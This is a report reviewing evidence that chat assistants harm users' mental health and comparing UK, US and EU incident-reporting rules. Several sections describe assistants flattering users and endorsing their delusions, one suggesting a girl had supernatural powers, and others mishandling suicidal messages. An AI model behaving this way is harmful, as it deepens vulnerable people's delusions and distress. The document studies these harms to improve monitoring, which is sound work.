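Nobody yet has a reliable estimate of how often chat assistants harm people. The trials are too small and short to detect rare events. The worst reported cases, including deaths, come from patient records, court cases and news stories, which cannot be used to calculate a rate. The trials show that a month of light use makes little difference to the average adult's mental health. Some also found that people grew more attached to the assistant or less satisfied with the company of others, neither of which a depression scale would measure.

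### Assistants made for mental health

The most detailed safety data come from Limbic Care, an app that teaches CBT through conversation. It combines a language model (GPT-4, in the version that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed) with software that checks both the user's messages and the model's replies. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run by researchers from the company that makes the app. They randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to the app or to a digital workbook with the same CBT content. Over six weeks, people spent an average of 61 minutes with the app and 16 minutes with the workbook, but PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.7 points in both groups.

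Every week, the researchers asked both groups whether they had had any new adverse physical or mental health events, whatever the cause. In the app group, 119 of 322 people (36.96 per cent) reported at least one event, compared with 80 of the 209 people analysed in the workbook group (38.28 per cent). Those counts give an odds ratio of 0.95, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.35. The paper reports a narrower interval, 0.80 to 1.30, which seems too precise for 531 people. App users described 190 events and criticised the app in only one of those descriptions, for failing to relieve stress at work.

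None of the events was serious, but 322 people are too few for that to be very reassuring. If a proportion *p* of users had a serious event, the chance of seeing none among 322 people would be (1 − *p*)³²², which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 0.93 per cent. Any true rate up to about 0.9 per cent is therefore compatible with the result. The same calculation applies to groups of other sizes, such as the pilot in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, in which 17 students completed a programme of group therapy supported by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the researchers recorded no adverse events.

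| People followed, with no events | Highest rate still compatible | Equivalent among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (the Claude pilot) | 16% | 160,000 |
| 322 (the Limbic app group) | 0.93% | 9,300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Even the 0.93 per cent limit assumes that the researchers would have heard about every serious event. About 17 per cent of app users did not answer the final survey, and a person in hospital is unlikely to fill one in. The trial also excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm. An hour of use over six weeks is far less than some people spend with general-purpose assistants.

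McFadyen and colleagues collected PHQ-9 scores every week but published average changes, not a deterioration rate. If the changes followed a normal distribution, the published averages and standard deviations would imply that roughly 2 per cent of app users and 3 or 4 per cent of workbook users got worse by six points or more, but this estimate is a weak substitute for a count. For some exploratory analyses, the researchers also removed nine people with extreme changes in score, which they considered probable measurement errors. This could have excluded someone who had become severely depressed.

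The therapy chatbot Therabot has better evidence of benefit. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) describes Therabot's 2025 trial, which had 210 participants, as the most rigorous to date and reports that the chatbot reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety, as well as eating disorder risk. Therabot ran on two openly available models, Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, which its developers had trained further on CBT transcripts. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, clinicians supervised all of its replies and had to correct it 13 times, for example after it gave inappropriate medical advice.

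The trial therefore tested Therabot together with a clinician. Without supervision, users might have acted on those 13 replies. The researchers also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, for whom a bad reply could be most dangerous. The results are good evidence for a supervised service with careful screening, but they are weak evidence about the safety of the same chatbot in an app store.

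Of the 21 studies in the scoping review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, only two described formal monitoring of adverse events, and none defined the term. One was the Therabot trial. The other tested a generative version of the chatbot Woebot and recorded four undesired messages, including one that approved of being hungover. In testing, HopeBot, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo to screen people for depression, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care.

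The lack of a definition makes these results hard to compare. The Therabot and Woebot teams counted mistakes by the assistant, while the Limbic team counted illnesses and other troubles in users' lives. A deployer needs both counts and should keep them separate, because an assistant can make a mistake that hurts nobody, and a user can get worse without the assistant making an obvious mistake.

Larger trials of the same kind would help detect common problems but not rare ones. If an assistant doubled the rate of serious events from one to two per 1,000 users, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

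### Randomised studies of general-purpose assistants

Most people who discuss their problems with an assistant use a general-purpose one such as ChatGPT. Several large experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested such assistants on ordinary adults, mainly to see how they affect loneliness, attachment and mood.

The most informative trial, reported by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 adults in the UK to different versions of Llama-3.1-70B. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make some versions warm, with jokes, simulated feelings and an interest in the user, and others cold and formal. They also assigned participants to discuss either emotional and personal matters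 or UK policy.

The assistant's warmth made no measurable difference to emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being (estimated difference 0 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05). People who discussed emotional matters ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than people who discussed politics (interval 0.01 to 0.11). This is very small, equivalent to about a third of a point on the PHQ-9 in the trials of unguided programmes.

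Discussing emotional matters may not have been harmful. Kirk and colleagues also followed a separate group who had only one conversation with the assistant. People who talked about emotional matters for a month were no worse off than this group, while people who talked about politics were slightly better off. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct cause of harm. This comparison is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned to the one-conversation or month-long study.

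A small minority of users could also be harmed without these averages changing much. If an assistant made 2 per cent of users worse by one standard deviation, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations.

The effects on attachment were clearer. People with a warm version were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more interested in future AI companionship. About 23 per cent of all participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependence. This pattern appeared in roughly 25 per cent of people with a warm version and 21 per cent of those with a cold one, or one additional person for every 23 who had the warm version. When the assistant was warm and the conversations were emotional, it appeared in one additional person for every 11.

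The paper calls these figures "numbers needed to harm", which is too strong because the pattern is not a diagnosis and a warm assistant did not worsen average health. The statistical tests were also one-sided, which makes a significant result easier to obtain. The finding still matters to deployers. Attachment peaked at about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (the unmodified model) to 1 (the warmest version), and the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28.

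People who use ChatGPT heavily tend to be lonelier, but this does not show that ChatGPT made them lonelier. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o every day for four weeks. Those who used it longest each day were lonelier at the end, depended on it more and socialised less. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes a day. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but people whose month went badly may have talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

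The researchers randomised the conversation topic and whether people typed or spoke. Those given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but were also less dependent on ChatGPT. Across all participants, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly. Because everyone used a chatbot, both changes could have had another cause, such as the time of year.

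In both experiments, people assigned to discuss personal matters did slightly worse on one measure of mental or social health, but the measures differed, so this is only a hint. Trials of older self-help raised the concern that paying attention to one's problems can be unhelpful without something constructive to do about them. These results would fit that explanation, but neither experiment tested it.

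Sycophancy may affect how people feel about their friends and family. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to an assistant that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, or to no assistant. After three weeks, people with the agreeing assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They did not spend less time with others. The effect is small, and the researchers classed this measure as exploratory, but adverse-event reports would be unlikely to capture this kind of change.

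In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three assistants without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the agreeing assistant, usually because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. A deployer that adjusts its assistant to please users may therefore make it more sycophantic, and deployers cannot treat high satisfaction ratings as evidence of safety.

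Reading transcripts can reveal problems before a trial starts. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. In an earlier pilot with 119 people, the researchers had noticed the model escalating the emotional content of some conversations, and they rewrote its instructions to prevent this. The main trial therefore could not measure how much harm the original behaviour would have done. It found that feelings of closeness to the assistant depended more on repeated use than on whether the assistant had personal information about the user.

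All these experiments involved short conversations, mostly with people who were not in crisis. They also used models that deployers have since replaced or will soon replace. By contrast, the people in the most alarming reports often used assistants for hours at a time over several months.

### Patient records and case reports

Psychiatric records come closest to providing a rate of severe harm. A research group led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched 10.7 million clinical notes on 53,974 patients who had used the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. The group searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings, and found them in 181 notes on 126 patients.

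Two of the researchers read these notes and agreed that chatbot use might have contributed to the symptoms of 38 patients. Eleven cases involved delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. The others included mania, obsessions, depression and anxiety, with fewer than five patients in each category.

The rate of harm cannot be calculated from these figures because nobody knows how many patients used a chatbot. Dividing 38 by all 53,974 patients gives 0.07 per cent, but this assumes that every patient used a chatbot and that staff always recorded any problem, although they did not routinely ask about chatbots. Dividing 38 by 126 gives 30 per cent, but this includes only patients whose chatbot use staff thought worth recording.

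In *New research*, Aarhus University's press release about the study, Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". Other cases probably went unrecorded, but the notes do not show how many. They also cannot show how many of the 38 would have become just as ill without a chatbot. Mentions of chatbots increased over time, and Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff.

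The researchers state that they have not established cause, but summaries of the study can omit this caution. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says that chatbot use "directly led to" worsening mental health and suicides. Safety staff who search such databases for warning signs should check the original study before recording a harm.

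Case reports describe fewer people in more detail. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who arrived at hospital with delusions and hallucinations. Over the previous three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had also been ill for a week with cold symptoms, confusion and total insomnia, and doctors investigated possible physical causes. The chatbot's replies may well have shaped her beliefs, but the timing alone does not show that they caused her psychosis.

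*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors judged that a chatbot was one of several factors in the deterioration, but not the main one. Such cases are probably common, and they are hard to describe with a yes-or-no question about cause, which is a good reason to record relatedness on a scale.

The largest public collection of cases belongs to the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that gathers accounts and chat logs from people who have had delusions linked to AI. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* that it holds almost 450 stories from 31 countries. Its founder estimates that only about 5 per cent of these conversations began with someone looking for therapy. People chose to submit their stories, so the figure may not apply to other cases. But if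 the estimate is roughly right, a deployer that monitors only conversations about mental health will notice many of these cases late or not at all.

### News reports

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 people who had a psychiatric crisis after using a chatbot. The chatbot was ChatGPT in 51 articles and Character.AI in ten. Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 described a death by suicide and 12 described a psychiatric hospital admission.

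These numbers count articles, although the review's abstract refers to some of them as cases. A death covered by ten outlets would be counted ten times. Nineteen of the 21 articles about minors described a death, but this does not mean that young users are at greater risk than adults, because newspapers are more likely to cover a death than a recovery, especially when the person was a child. Lawsuits also bring cases to journalists' attention. Of the 45 articles with information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit.

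Of the 71 articles, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one relied mainly on police or medical documents. Only four discussed another possible explanation for what had happened. The person's psychiatric history was unknown or unreported in more than half of the articles.

Chung and colleagues did not try to verify the events, and their review cannot show how common such events are. The cases are still useful for safety work, because a genuine and complete chat log is good evidence of what an assistant wrote. If an assistant encouraged a suicidal person to harm themselves, its deployer should correct that behaviour even if the person would have died without it.

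### Figures from companies

Only the companies that deploy chat assistants know how many people use them, which is needed to calculate a rate of harm, but they have published very little. The best-known figure is still OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users are in crisis.

Later papers disagree about what the figure counts. *The Parallel Consultation* describes it as the share of users who express suicidal thoughts, while *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* refers to more than a million users with signs of severe mental distress. These are different groups, since a person can have delusions without being suicidal. A company that publishes such a figure should define it exactly and use the same definition every year.

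Even with a clear definition, the figure would not measure harm, because it has no baseline or comparison group. It also depends on how accurately the company identifies a crisis. If software did the counting and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who were not in crisis, those errors would account for 0.1 per cent of users, two-thirds of the published figure. And a weekly figure does not show whether the same people are in crisis each week.

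Researchers can get some of this information without the companies. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) used ChatGPT histories donated by 766 people, who also completed a depression questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini labelled 6,639 of their 187,093 conversations (3.5 per cent) as concerning mental health. The researchers call these labels exploratory, and people willing to donate their histories may differ from other users. Because participants completed the questionnaire only once, the study cannot show whether anyone got worse. If they completed it again every few months, the study could estimate a deterioration rate for a general-purpose assistant, which no company has published.

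### How an assistant might cause harm

**Agreement with false beliefs** is the mechanism with the most direct evidence. A sycophantic assistant can endorse a user's delusion and add details to it. If someone suspects a neighbour is watching them, the assistant may suggest reasons for the neighbour's behaviour, and the person may return the next day more certain, with new evidence to discuss. Østergaard argues that this tendency to validate users' beliefs strengthens grandiose and paranoid delusions.

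Chat logs support this account. Mills Rodrigo describes two studies of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. The researchers concluded that users and chatbots both contributed to the delusions. People often introduced a belief, and the chatbot acted as "a flywheel" that kept it going. The studies included only people whose conversations had gone badly, so it is unclear how often an assistant agrees with a false belief without further effect.

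It would be unethical to give people with psychosis an assistant designed to agree with them. But a trial could take people who already use an assistant and randomly give half of them a version that questions unusual beliefs. If agreement causes harm, fewer people should get worse in that half than in the other.

**Escalation over long conversations.** The emotional escalation that Akbulut and colleagues noticed in their pilot happened in sessions of 15 to 20 minutes, and it has more time to develop in a conversation that continues for weeks. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that people can be harmed even when no single message is unsafe, for example through lost sleep, compulsive use or withdrawal from other people. A detector that checks each message separately would miss this, and so would ASTRA, which reads whole conversations, if the harm developed across many of them.

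Someone who feels better after talking to an assistant may stop or postpone treatment. One man interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) stopped taking medication and left therapy after his AI companion helped him manage stress. He considered this a success, and he may have been right. A woman in the same study took her medication more reliably because of her AI companion's support.

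The Limbic trial is the only randomised evidence on whether chat assistants displace therapy, and it does not support the idea that they do. By the end, people in both the app and workbook groups said they were more likely to see a therapist within three months, with no clear difference between the groups. However, these were only intentions, and the app delivered CBT. A companion that presents itself as a friend or partner might have a different effect.

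**Displacement of human contact.** *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of AI companions predicts lower well-being, and that reduced contact with other people partly explains the link. Some of the link could also exist because lonely people are more likely to want an AI companion. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues found no fall in time spent with others over three weeks, but lower satisfaction with that time. This dissatisfaction might lead people to withdraw later, but the experiment was too short to test that.

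### Whether assistants help more people than they hurt

The strongest argument for assistants is that many of their users would otherwise have no help. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite estimates that up to 85 per cent of people with a mental disorder receive no care, especially in poorer countries. In the United States, according to Mills Rodrigo, about 40 per cent of adolescents who had major depression in 2023 went untreated. For these people, it makes more sense to compare an assistant with no treatment than with a good therapist.

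Studies of assistants other than Therabot have also found some benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students given access to the Flourish app for six weeks had more positive emotions than a control group, though not fewer negative ones. Experiments summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that a conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube. In another study, daily texting with a companion helped less than texting with a randomly chosen person. Even in the Danish records, which are more likely to mention harm than benefit, 32 patients seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less alone.

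Most of these benefits are short-term. The best results come from products made for mental health, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT or similar assistants. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt better straight after talking to a warm assistant, but the effect faded over the month, and the conversations did not improve their mental health. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites research that found no substantial effect of chatbots on depression or anxiety after three months.

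Assistants quite likely help more people than they hurt, if a pleasant or useful conversation counts as help. But counting people ignores how much each person was helped or hurt. Suppose an assistant slightly improved the mood of 100,000 people and caused 100 psychotic episodes. It would have helped 1,000 people for each one it harmed, but it could still have done more harm than good. Many of those episodes might also be preventable without losing the benefits, for example by making the assistant less likely to agree with delusions. A deployer that believes its product does good overall therefore has as much reason to look for such harms as one that doubts it.

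## What deployers are already required to report

A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression must tell a regulator if the product may have put somebody in hospital. A company whose general-purpose assistant has the same conversations usually has no such duty, because the law treats its product as ordinary software rather than a medical device. Britain, the United States and the European Union all classify these products mainly by what the maker intends them to do.

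### The medical-device boundary

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Under *Digital Mental Health Technology*, the agency's guidance for makers of mental health software, a product is likely to be a device if it has a medical purpose and does more than store, pass on or display information.

A product has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task, such as diagnosis, monitoring, treatment or prevention, for symptoms that a clinician might diagnose or consider relevant. For example, a sleep app has no medical purpose if its maker limits it to mild, everyday sleep problems, but it does if the maker also offers it for insomnia disorder or claims that better sleep can prevent depression.

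The amount of processing matters because the guidance exempts software that works like a book. One of MHRA's examples is software with ten modules of fixed text, audio and video, and worksheets that the user fills in and saves. Marta's eight-lesson programme could fall outside device law for this reason, even though she used it for depression. If it also added up her PHQ-9 answers, the maker would need user studies showing that typical users could spot and check a wrong total. Interactive or personalised content removes the exemption, as in MHRA's example of an exercise where the user writes a distressing thought on a leaf and watches it float down a river. The exemption therefore depends on how the software works, which is a poor guide to which programme is more likely to upset someone.

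A chat assistant always does enough processing to qualify as a medical device, so its status depends on its purpose. A disclaimer on the company's website does not settle what that purpose is. MHRA describes a product whose website promises only better well-being, but either its social media posts suggest that it reduces the risk of depression or doctors regularly recommend it to people with moderate depression. The maker should either treat the product as a device or remove the claims and make sure that nobody uses it medically. MHRA also suggests monitoring how people use a product to check whether its stated purpose is accurate.

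It is unclear whether device regulation covers general-purpose assistants. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), a press release from 23 November, cites research in which 37 per cent of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or well-being, and says that some of these chatbots may be subject to device regulation and others may not. Popular use alone probably does not turn an assistant into a device, because the legal definition concerns intended purpose. But MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from a workshop on separating medical from non-medical AI, notes that a manufacturer's intent does not always determine a model's output. An assistant sold for drafting letters may well produce a CBT exercise if a user asks for one.

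The guidance also gives companies that want to stay outside device law a reason not to measure symptoms at all, which MHRA may not have intended. One of its signs of a medical purpose is that a product includes a scale such as the PHQ-9 and lets people continue whatever their score. Adding the PHQ-9 to a general assistant to find out whether users are getting worse therefore strengthens the case that the assistant is a device. A deployer could avoid this by turning away high scorers, but it would then stop monitoring the people who most need it. One sign is unlikely to decide the matter alone, and MHRA answers enquiries from makers who are unsure.

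### Serious incidents in Britain

New rules on post-market surveillance, the collection and analysis of safety information once a product is in public use, took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. According to the MHRA's *Introduction and scope* (2025), they cover devices that reach the market or enter service from that date. Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules instead.

The duties fall on the manufacturer, which may not be the deployer. If a clinic offers its patients a therapy app made by another company, that company has to report. *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2024) require the manufacturer to keep a written plan for gathering incidents, side effects, complaints and users' experiences. The plan must include the statistical method for recognising a significant rise in incidents, so the manufacturer has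 to decide in advance what would count as one.

MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* (2025) sets out a three-part test for a serious incident, the kind that manufacturers must report:

1. An event has happened, or somebody has found a problem that could lead to one.
2. The manufacturer's device is suspected of contributing to it, including through a side effect.
3. The problem led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in somebody's health.

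"Serious deterioration" here includes hospital admission, life-threatening illness or injury, permanent impairment and chronic disease. Marta's seven-point rise on the PHQ-9, a symptom scale, would not meet this definition on its own. Her broken hip did put her in hospital, but the manufacturer would not have to report it because nobody suspects that the programme contributed to her fall.

The test also covers near misses. Suppose a therapy app describes a suicide method to a suicidal user, who then closes the app and rings a friend. The manufacturer must report the reply even though nobody was harmed, because the same reply could contribute to a death if it happened again.

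| Type of incident | Latest date for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious public health threat | 2 days after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Death, or a serious deterioration that the manufacturer had not anticipated | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days (previously 30) |

A deterioration is unanticipated if the manufacturer's existing risk analysis does not cover it. The time limit for reporting runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, however it does so, and MHRA's instructions allow for reports prompted by a journal article or a social media post. A manufacturer that reads in a newspaper that its app may have contributed to a death therefore cannot wait for the family to complain before it reports.

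Manufacturers also cannot wait to report an incident until they know its cause. MHRA's *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2025) lists 29 reportable incidents. In one, a patient with kidney failure dies during dialysis, and the manufacturer cannot tell whether its machine played any part. It must still report the death on time, and can correct the record later. In another, a patient has a heart attack after receiving a stent, and the manufacturer must report it even though the instructions already list heart attack as a possible complication. By the same reasoning, a therapy app's warning that users may feel worse before they feel better does not excuse its maker from reporting someone who became seriously ill.

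None of the 29 cases involves a conversation. MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) describes mental health examples that the agency added to separate guidance for software makers. They include AI assessments that lead to a wrong diagnosis, and therapy chatbots that respond dangerously, "such as enabling suicidal thoughts or delusions". The examples make it clear that words on a screen can amount to a serious incident. They are less help in deciding how bad a reply must be before it counts, such as whether a chatbot need only agree once that a user's neighbours sound hostile, or must spend a month helping to prove that they are spies.

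A maker that screens its transcripts may find many replies near that line. The MHRA advises, "If in doubt about whether to report an incident, report it." If several similar incidents have a known cause, or the maker has already taken corrective action, it can ask to send periodic summaries instead of separate reports. It must also report a significant rise in the number or severity of incidents above the level it expected, if the rise could change the balance of the product's risks and benefits. The maker of a new chatbot will have little evidence for estimating that level.

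The number of reports is a poor measure of harm because a company that looks hard for incidents will have more to report than one that ignores its transcripts. The MHRA should therefore be wary of treating a company with no reports as safer.

The rules are likely to become stricter. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a national commission recommended continuous monitoring of AI medical devices in use. The commission also called for a way for the public to search for adverse incidents involving a particular device, and for stronger MHRA enforcement powers. Robinson's *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations in October. This does not by itself change the law. Because the proposals concern medical devices, they would not require the maker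 of a general assistant to report anything.

### Reports from the public

Users can report problems themselves through the Yellow Card scheme, which began as a way for health professionals to report the side effects of medicines. A report may help protect other people, but the person who makes it gets no treatment or compensation through it. Most of the specialists on Taher's 2024 panel had not known the scheme covered digital therapies, and other people seem to know even less.

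*Digital Mental Health Technology* (Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad, 2025), a study commissioned by the MHRA, drew on focus groups with 131 adults and 39 teenagers and interviews with 30 professionals, including doctors, therapists and social workers. Few users had heard of the Yellow Card scheme, and no participant, professionals included, named it unprompted as the place to report harm from a mental health app. The researchers also cite an unpublished 2024 survey in which 14 per cent of the public felt they knew at least a little about the scheme. Focus groups cannot give a precise rate of awareness, but 59 of the 131 adults had previously reacted badly to a medicine or medical device, so they had more reason than most people to have come across the scheme.

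Better publicity would remove only some of the barriers to reporting. Participants said that someone whose mental health got worse might not suspect the app, because so much else in their life could explain it. Some felt they had no right to complain about a free product and would just delete it. Others doubted that a regulator would act, or thought reporting would be too hard while they were unwell. These barriers probably affect the people an app has harmed most, especially if their illness makes them blame themselves. A low number of Yellow Card reports is therefore weak evidence that an app is safe.

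Participants who saw the Yellow Card website liked it, but could not tell that it accepted reports about mental health apps. MHRA has since edited the site to make this clearer, according to *Digital Mental Health Technology*, the web page for its wider programme. Participants more strongly wanted a way to report inside the app, which would also reach people who never look for a regulator.

The scheme is also limited for users of chat assistants, because in January 2026 MHRA advised people to use it if a *regulated* mental health technology causes harm or distress. Someone who became ill after using a general assistant would first have to work out whether it was regulated, by looking for a safety mark or searching MHRA's register. If the product is regulated, MHRA can pass a report from the public to the manufacturer, which must investigate and respond within the usual time limits. If MHRA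 decides that the incident meets the test, the manufacturer must treat it as serious even if it disagrees.

### The United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates software that its maker intends to diagnose or treat a condition, but it leaves most low-risk wellness products alone. Under the FDA's medical device reporting rule, a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to either if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

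The FDA's definition of a serious injury is narrower than the British idea of serious deterioration. It covers an injury or illness that is life-threatening, causes permanent physical impairment or damage, or needs medical treatment to prevent such impairment. A suicide attempt that endangers someone's life clearly qualifies. Hospital admission is not one of the criteria, so a week on a psychiatric ward may not qualify unless the person's life was at risk.

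In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, about mental health devices based on generative AI. At the time, it had authorised none. The committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, and versions available without a prescription or to children. Members thought such products might help people who cannot get care, but wanted good trial evidence, a role for clinicians and continued monitoring after release. They were more worried about versions that people could use without a clinician. The committee's advice does not bind the FDA. In October 2026, American and British officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

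Some states regulate chatbots under laws separate from medical device law. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has required operators since January 2026 to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users. From 1 July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that describes their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts and gives the number of times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the data. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for suicidal users but no regular report. These are the terms enacted in 2025, so deployers should check for later amendments.

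California's figure will help show whether operators refer people at all, but like any count of alerts, it will not measure harm. It also leaves out anyone who developed a delusion without mentioning suicide.

It is debatable whether California's law covers general-purpose assistants. The law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Many general-purpose assistants can do both, even if their makers sell them for work, but the law excludes some products, such as customer service bots. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that policymakers gain nothing meaningful by separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship, since the risks come from the same technology and design. If other states accept that argument, laws like California's will cover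 more general-purpose assistants.

### The European Union

EU device law defines a serious incident much as the British rules do and sets the same reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days. The manufacturer normally reports to the authority of the country where the incident happened.

The EU's AI Act adds a separate duty to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI medical devices that need certification by an outside body, as most therapy chatbots sold as devices would. The main high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them that July. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The delay should make little difference to makers of therapy apps because, for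 medical devices, the Act requires extra reports only about breaches of fundamental rights. Reports of illness and injury will still go through device law.

A general assistant is not normally a high-risk system. However, since August 2025 the Act has placed a different duty on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to a person's health that an AI system directly or indirectly caused. On its face, that could include one user's psychiatric illness. But the provider has to conclude that its system led to the harm, which is a much harder test than the suspicion that triggers a report under device law. A smaller company that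 builds an assistant on another company's model does not have this duty itself.

### One hospital admission, two products

Owen, an invented user, talks to a chatbot every night for five weeks about his belief that his neighbours are filming him. The chatbot agrees and suggests where the cameras might be. He stops sleeping, and doctors admit him to a psychiatric ward with delusions. On 1 March his sister emails screenshots to the company that makes the chatbot.

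| | Therapy app sold to treat depression | General-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Manufacturer reports to MHRA by 11 March, or by 16 March if its risk analysis already covered delusions | No report under device law |
| United States | Manufacturer reports to the FDA by 31 March if Owen's illness meets the definition of serious injury, or if the replies were a malfunction likely to cause one | No report to the FDA; in California, possibly an annual count of crisis referrals |
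| European Union | Manufacturer reports to the national authority, with the same two dates as in Britain | Usually no report by the deployer; the provider of a very powerful model may have to inform the AI Office |

In Britain, the therapy app's manufacturer must report the case because Owen went to hospital and the screenshots give good reason to suspect that the app contributed. It does not need to establish whether he would have become ill anyway. The later deadline depends on whether the manufacturer's risk analysis covered delusions. After so many public reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions, a manufacturer would find it hard to explain leaving them out.

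In the United States, the same manufacturer could more easily decide not to report. Owen's life may never have been in danger, and delusions do not easily meet a definition based on permanent physical impairment. The malfunction rule gives a stronger reason to report, because a therapy app that helps a user look for imaginary cameras is not working as its maker intended, and the same behaviour could endanger the life of someone who was also suicidal.

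If Owen used a general assistant, his case would probably be missing even from California's annual figures. He never mentioned suicide, so the assistant had no reason to refer him to a crisis service. If it had referred him, the figures would include the referral but not his admission. In the EU, his case might reach the AI Office if the company provides a model with systemic risk and accepts that the conversations led to his illness. In Britain, device law would not require the company to investigate his sister's email or even keep a record of it.

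## A surveillance programme for chat assistants

Where the law requires no reports, a deployer has to decide how to check whether its assistant is making users' mental health worse. It needs to find individual cases as serious as Owen's, which reports and clinical review can do. It also needs to measure whether the product causes more users to get worse, which requires comparing randomly assigned groups. No deployer has published results from a programme that does both, so the procedure has to borrow from clinical trials, drug safety and software testing, and several of its details rest on judgement.

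### Define the events

A deployer should define what it will count before it collects data, and it should count adverse events in users' lives separately from faults in the assistant's replies. Owen's hospital admission is an adverse event, while the chatbot's suggestions about where his neighbours had hidden cameras are faults. The deployer should correct those faults even if he would have become ill anyway.

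*Digital Adverse Events* proposes classifying each event by its type, severity and presumed mechanism, and by the user's vulnerability and the system's features. Reviewers should leave the mechanism blank at first so that they don't settle on a cause before they have the facts.

A panel of a few thousand people can report every event, including colds and broken hips, but a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users cannot collect that much, so its public report form needs a shorter list. Which events to include is a judgement, but a reasonable list would cover deaths, suicide attempts, self-harm, psychiatric admissions, new delusions or mania, and anything else that the person reporting blames on the assistant.

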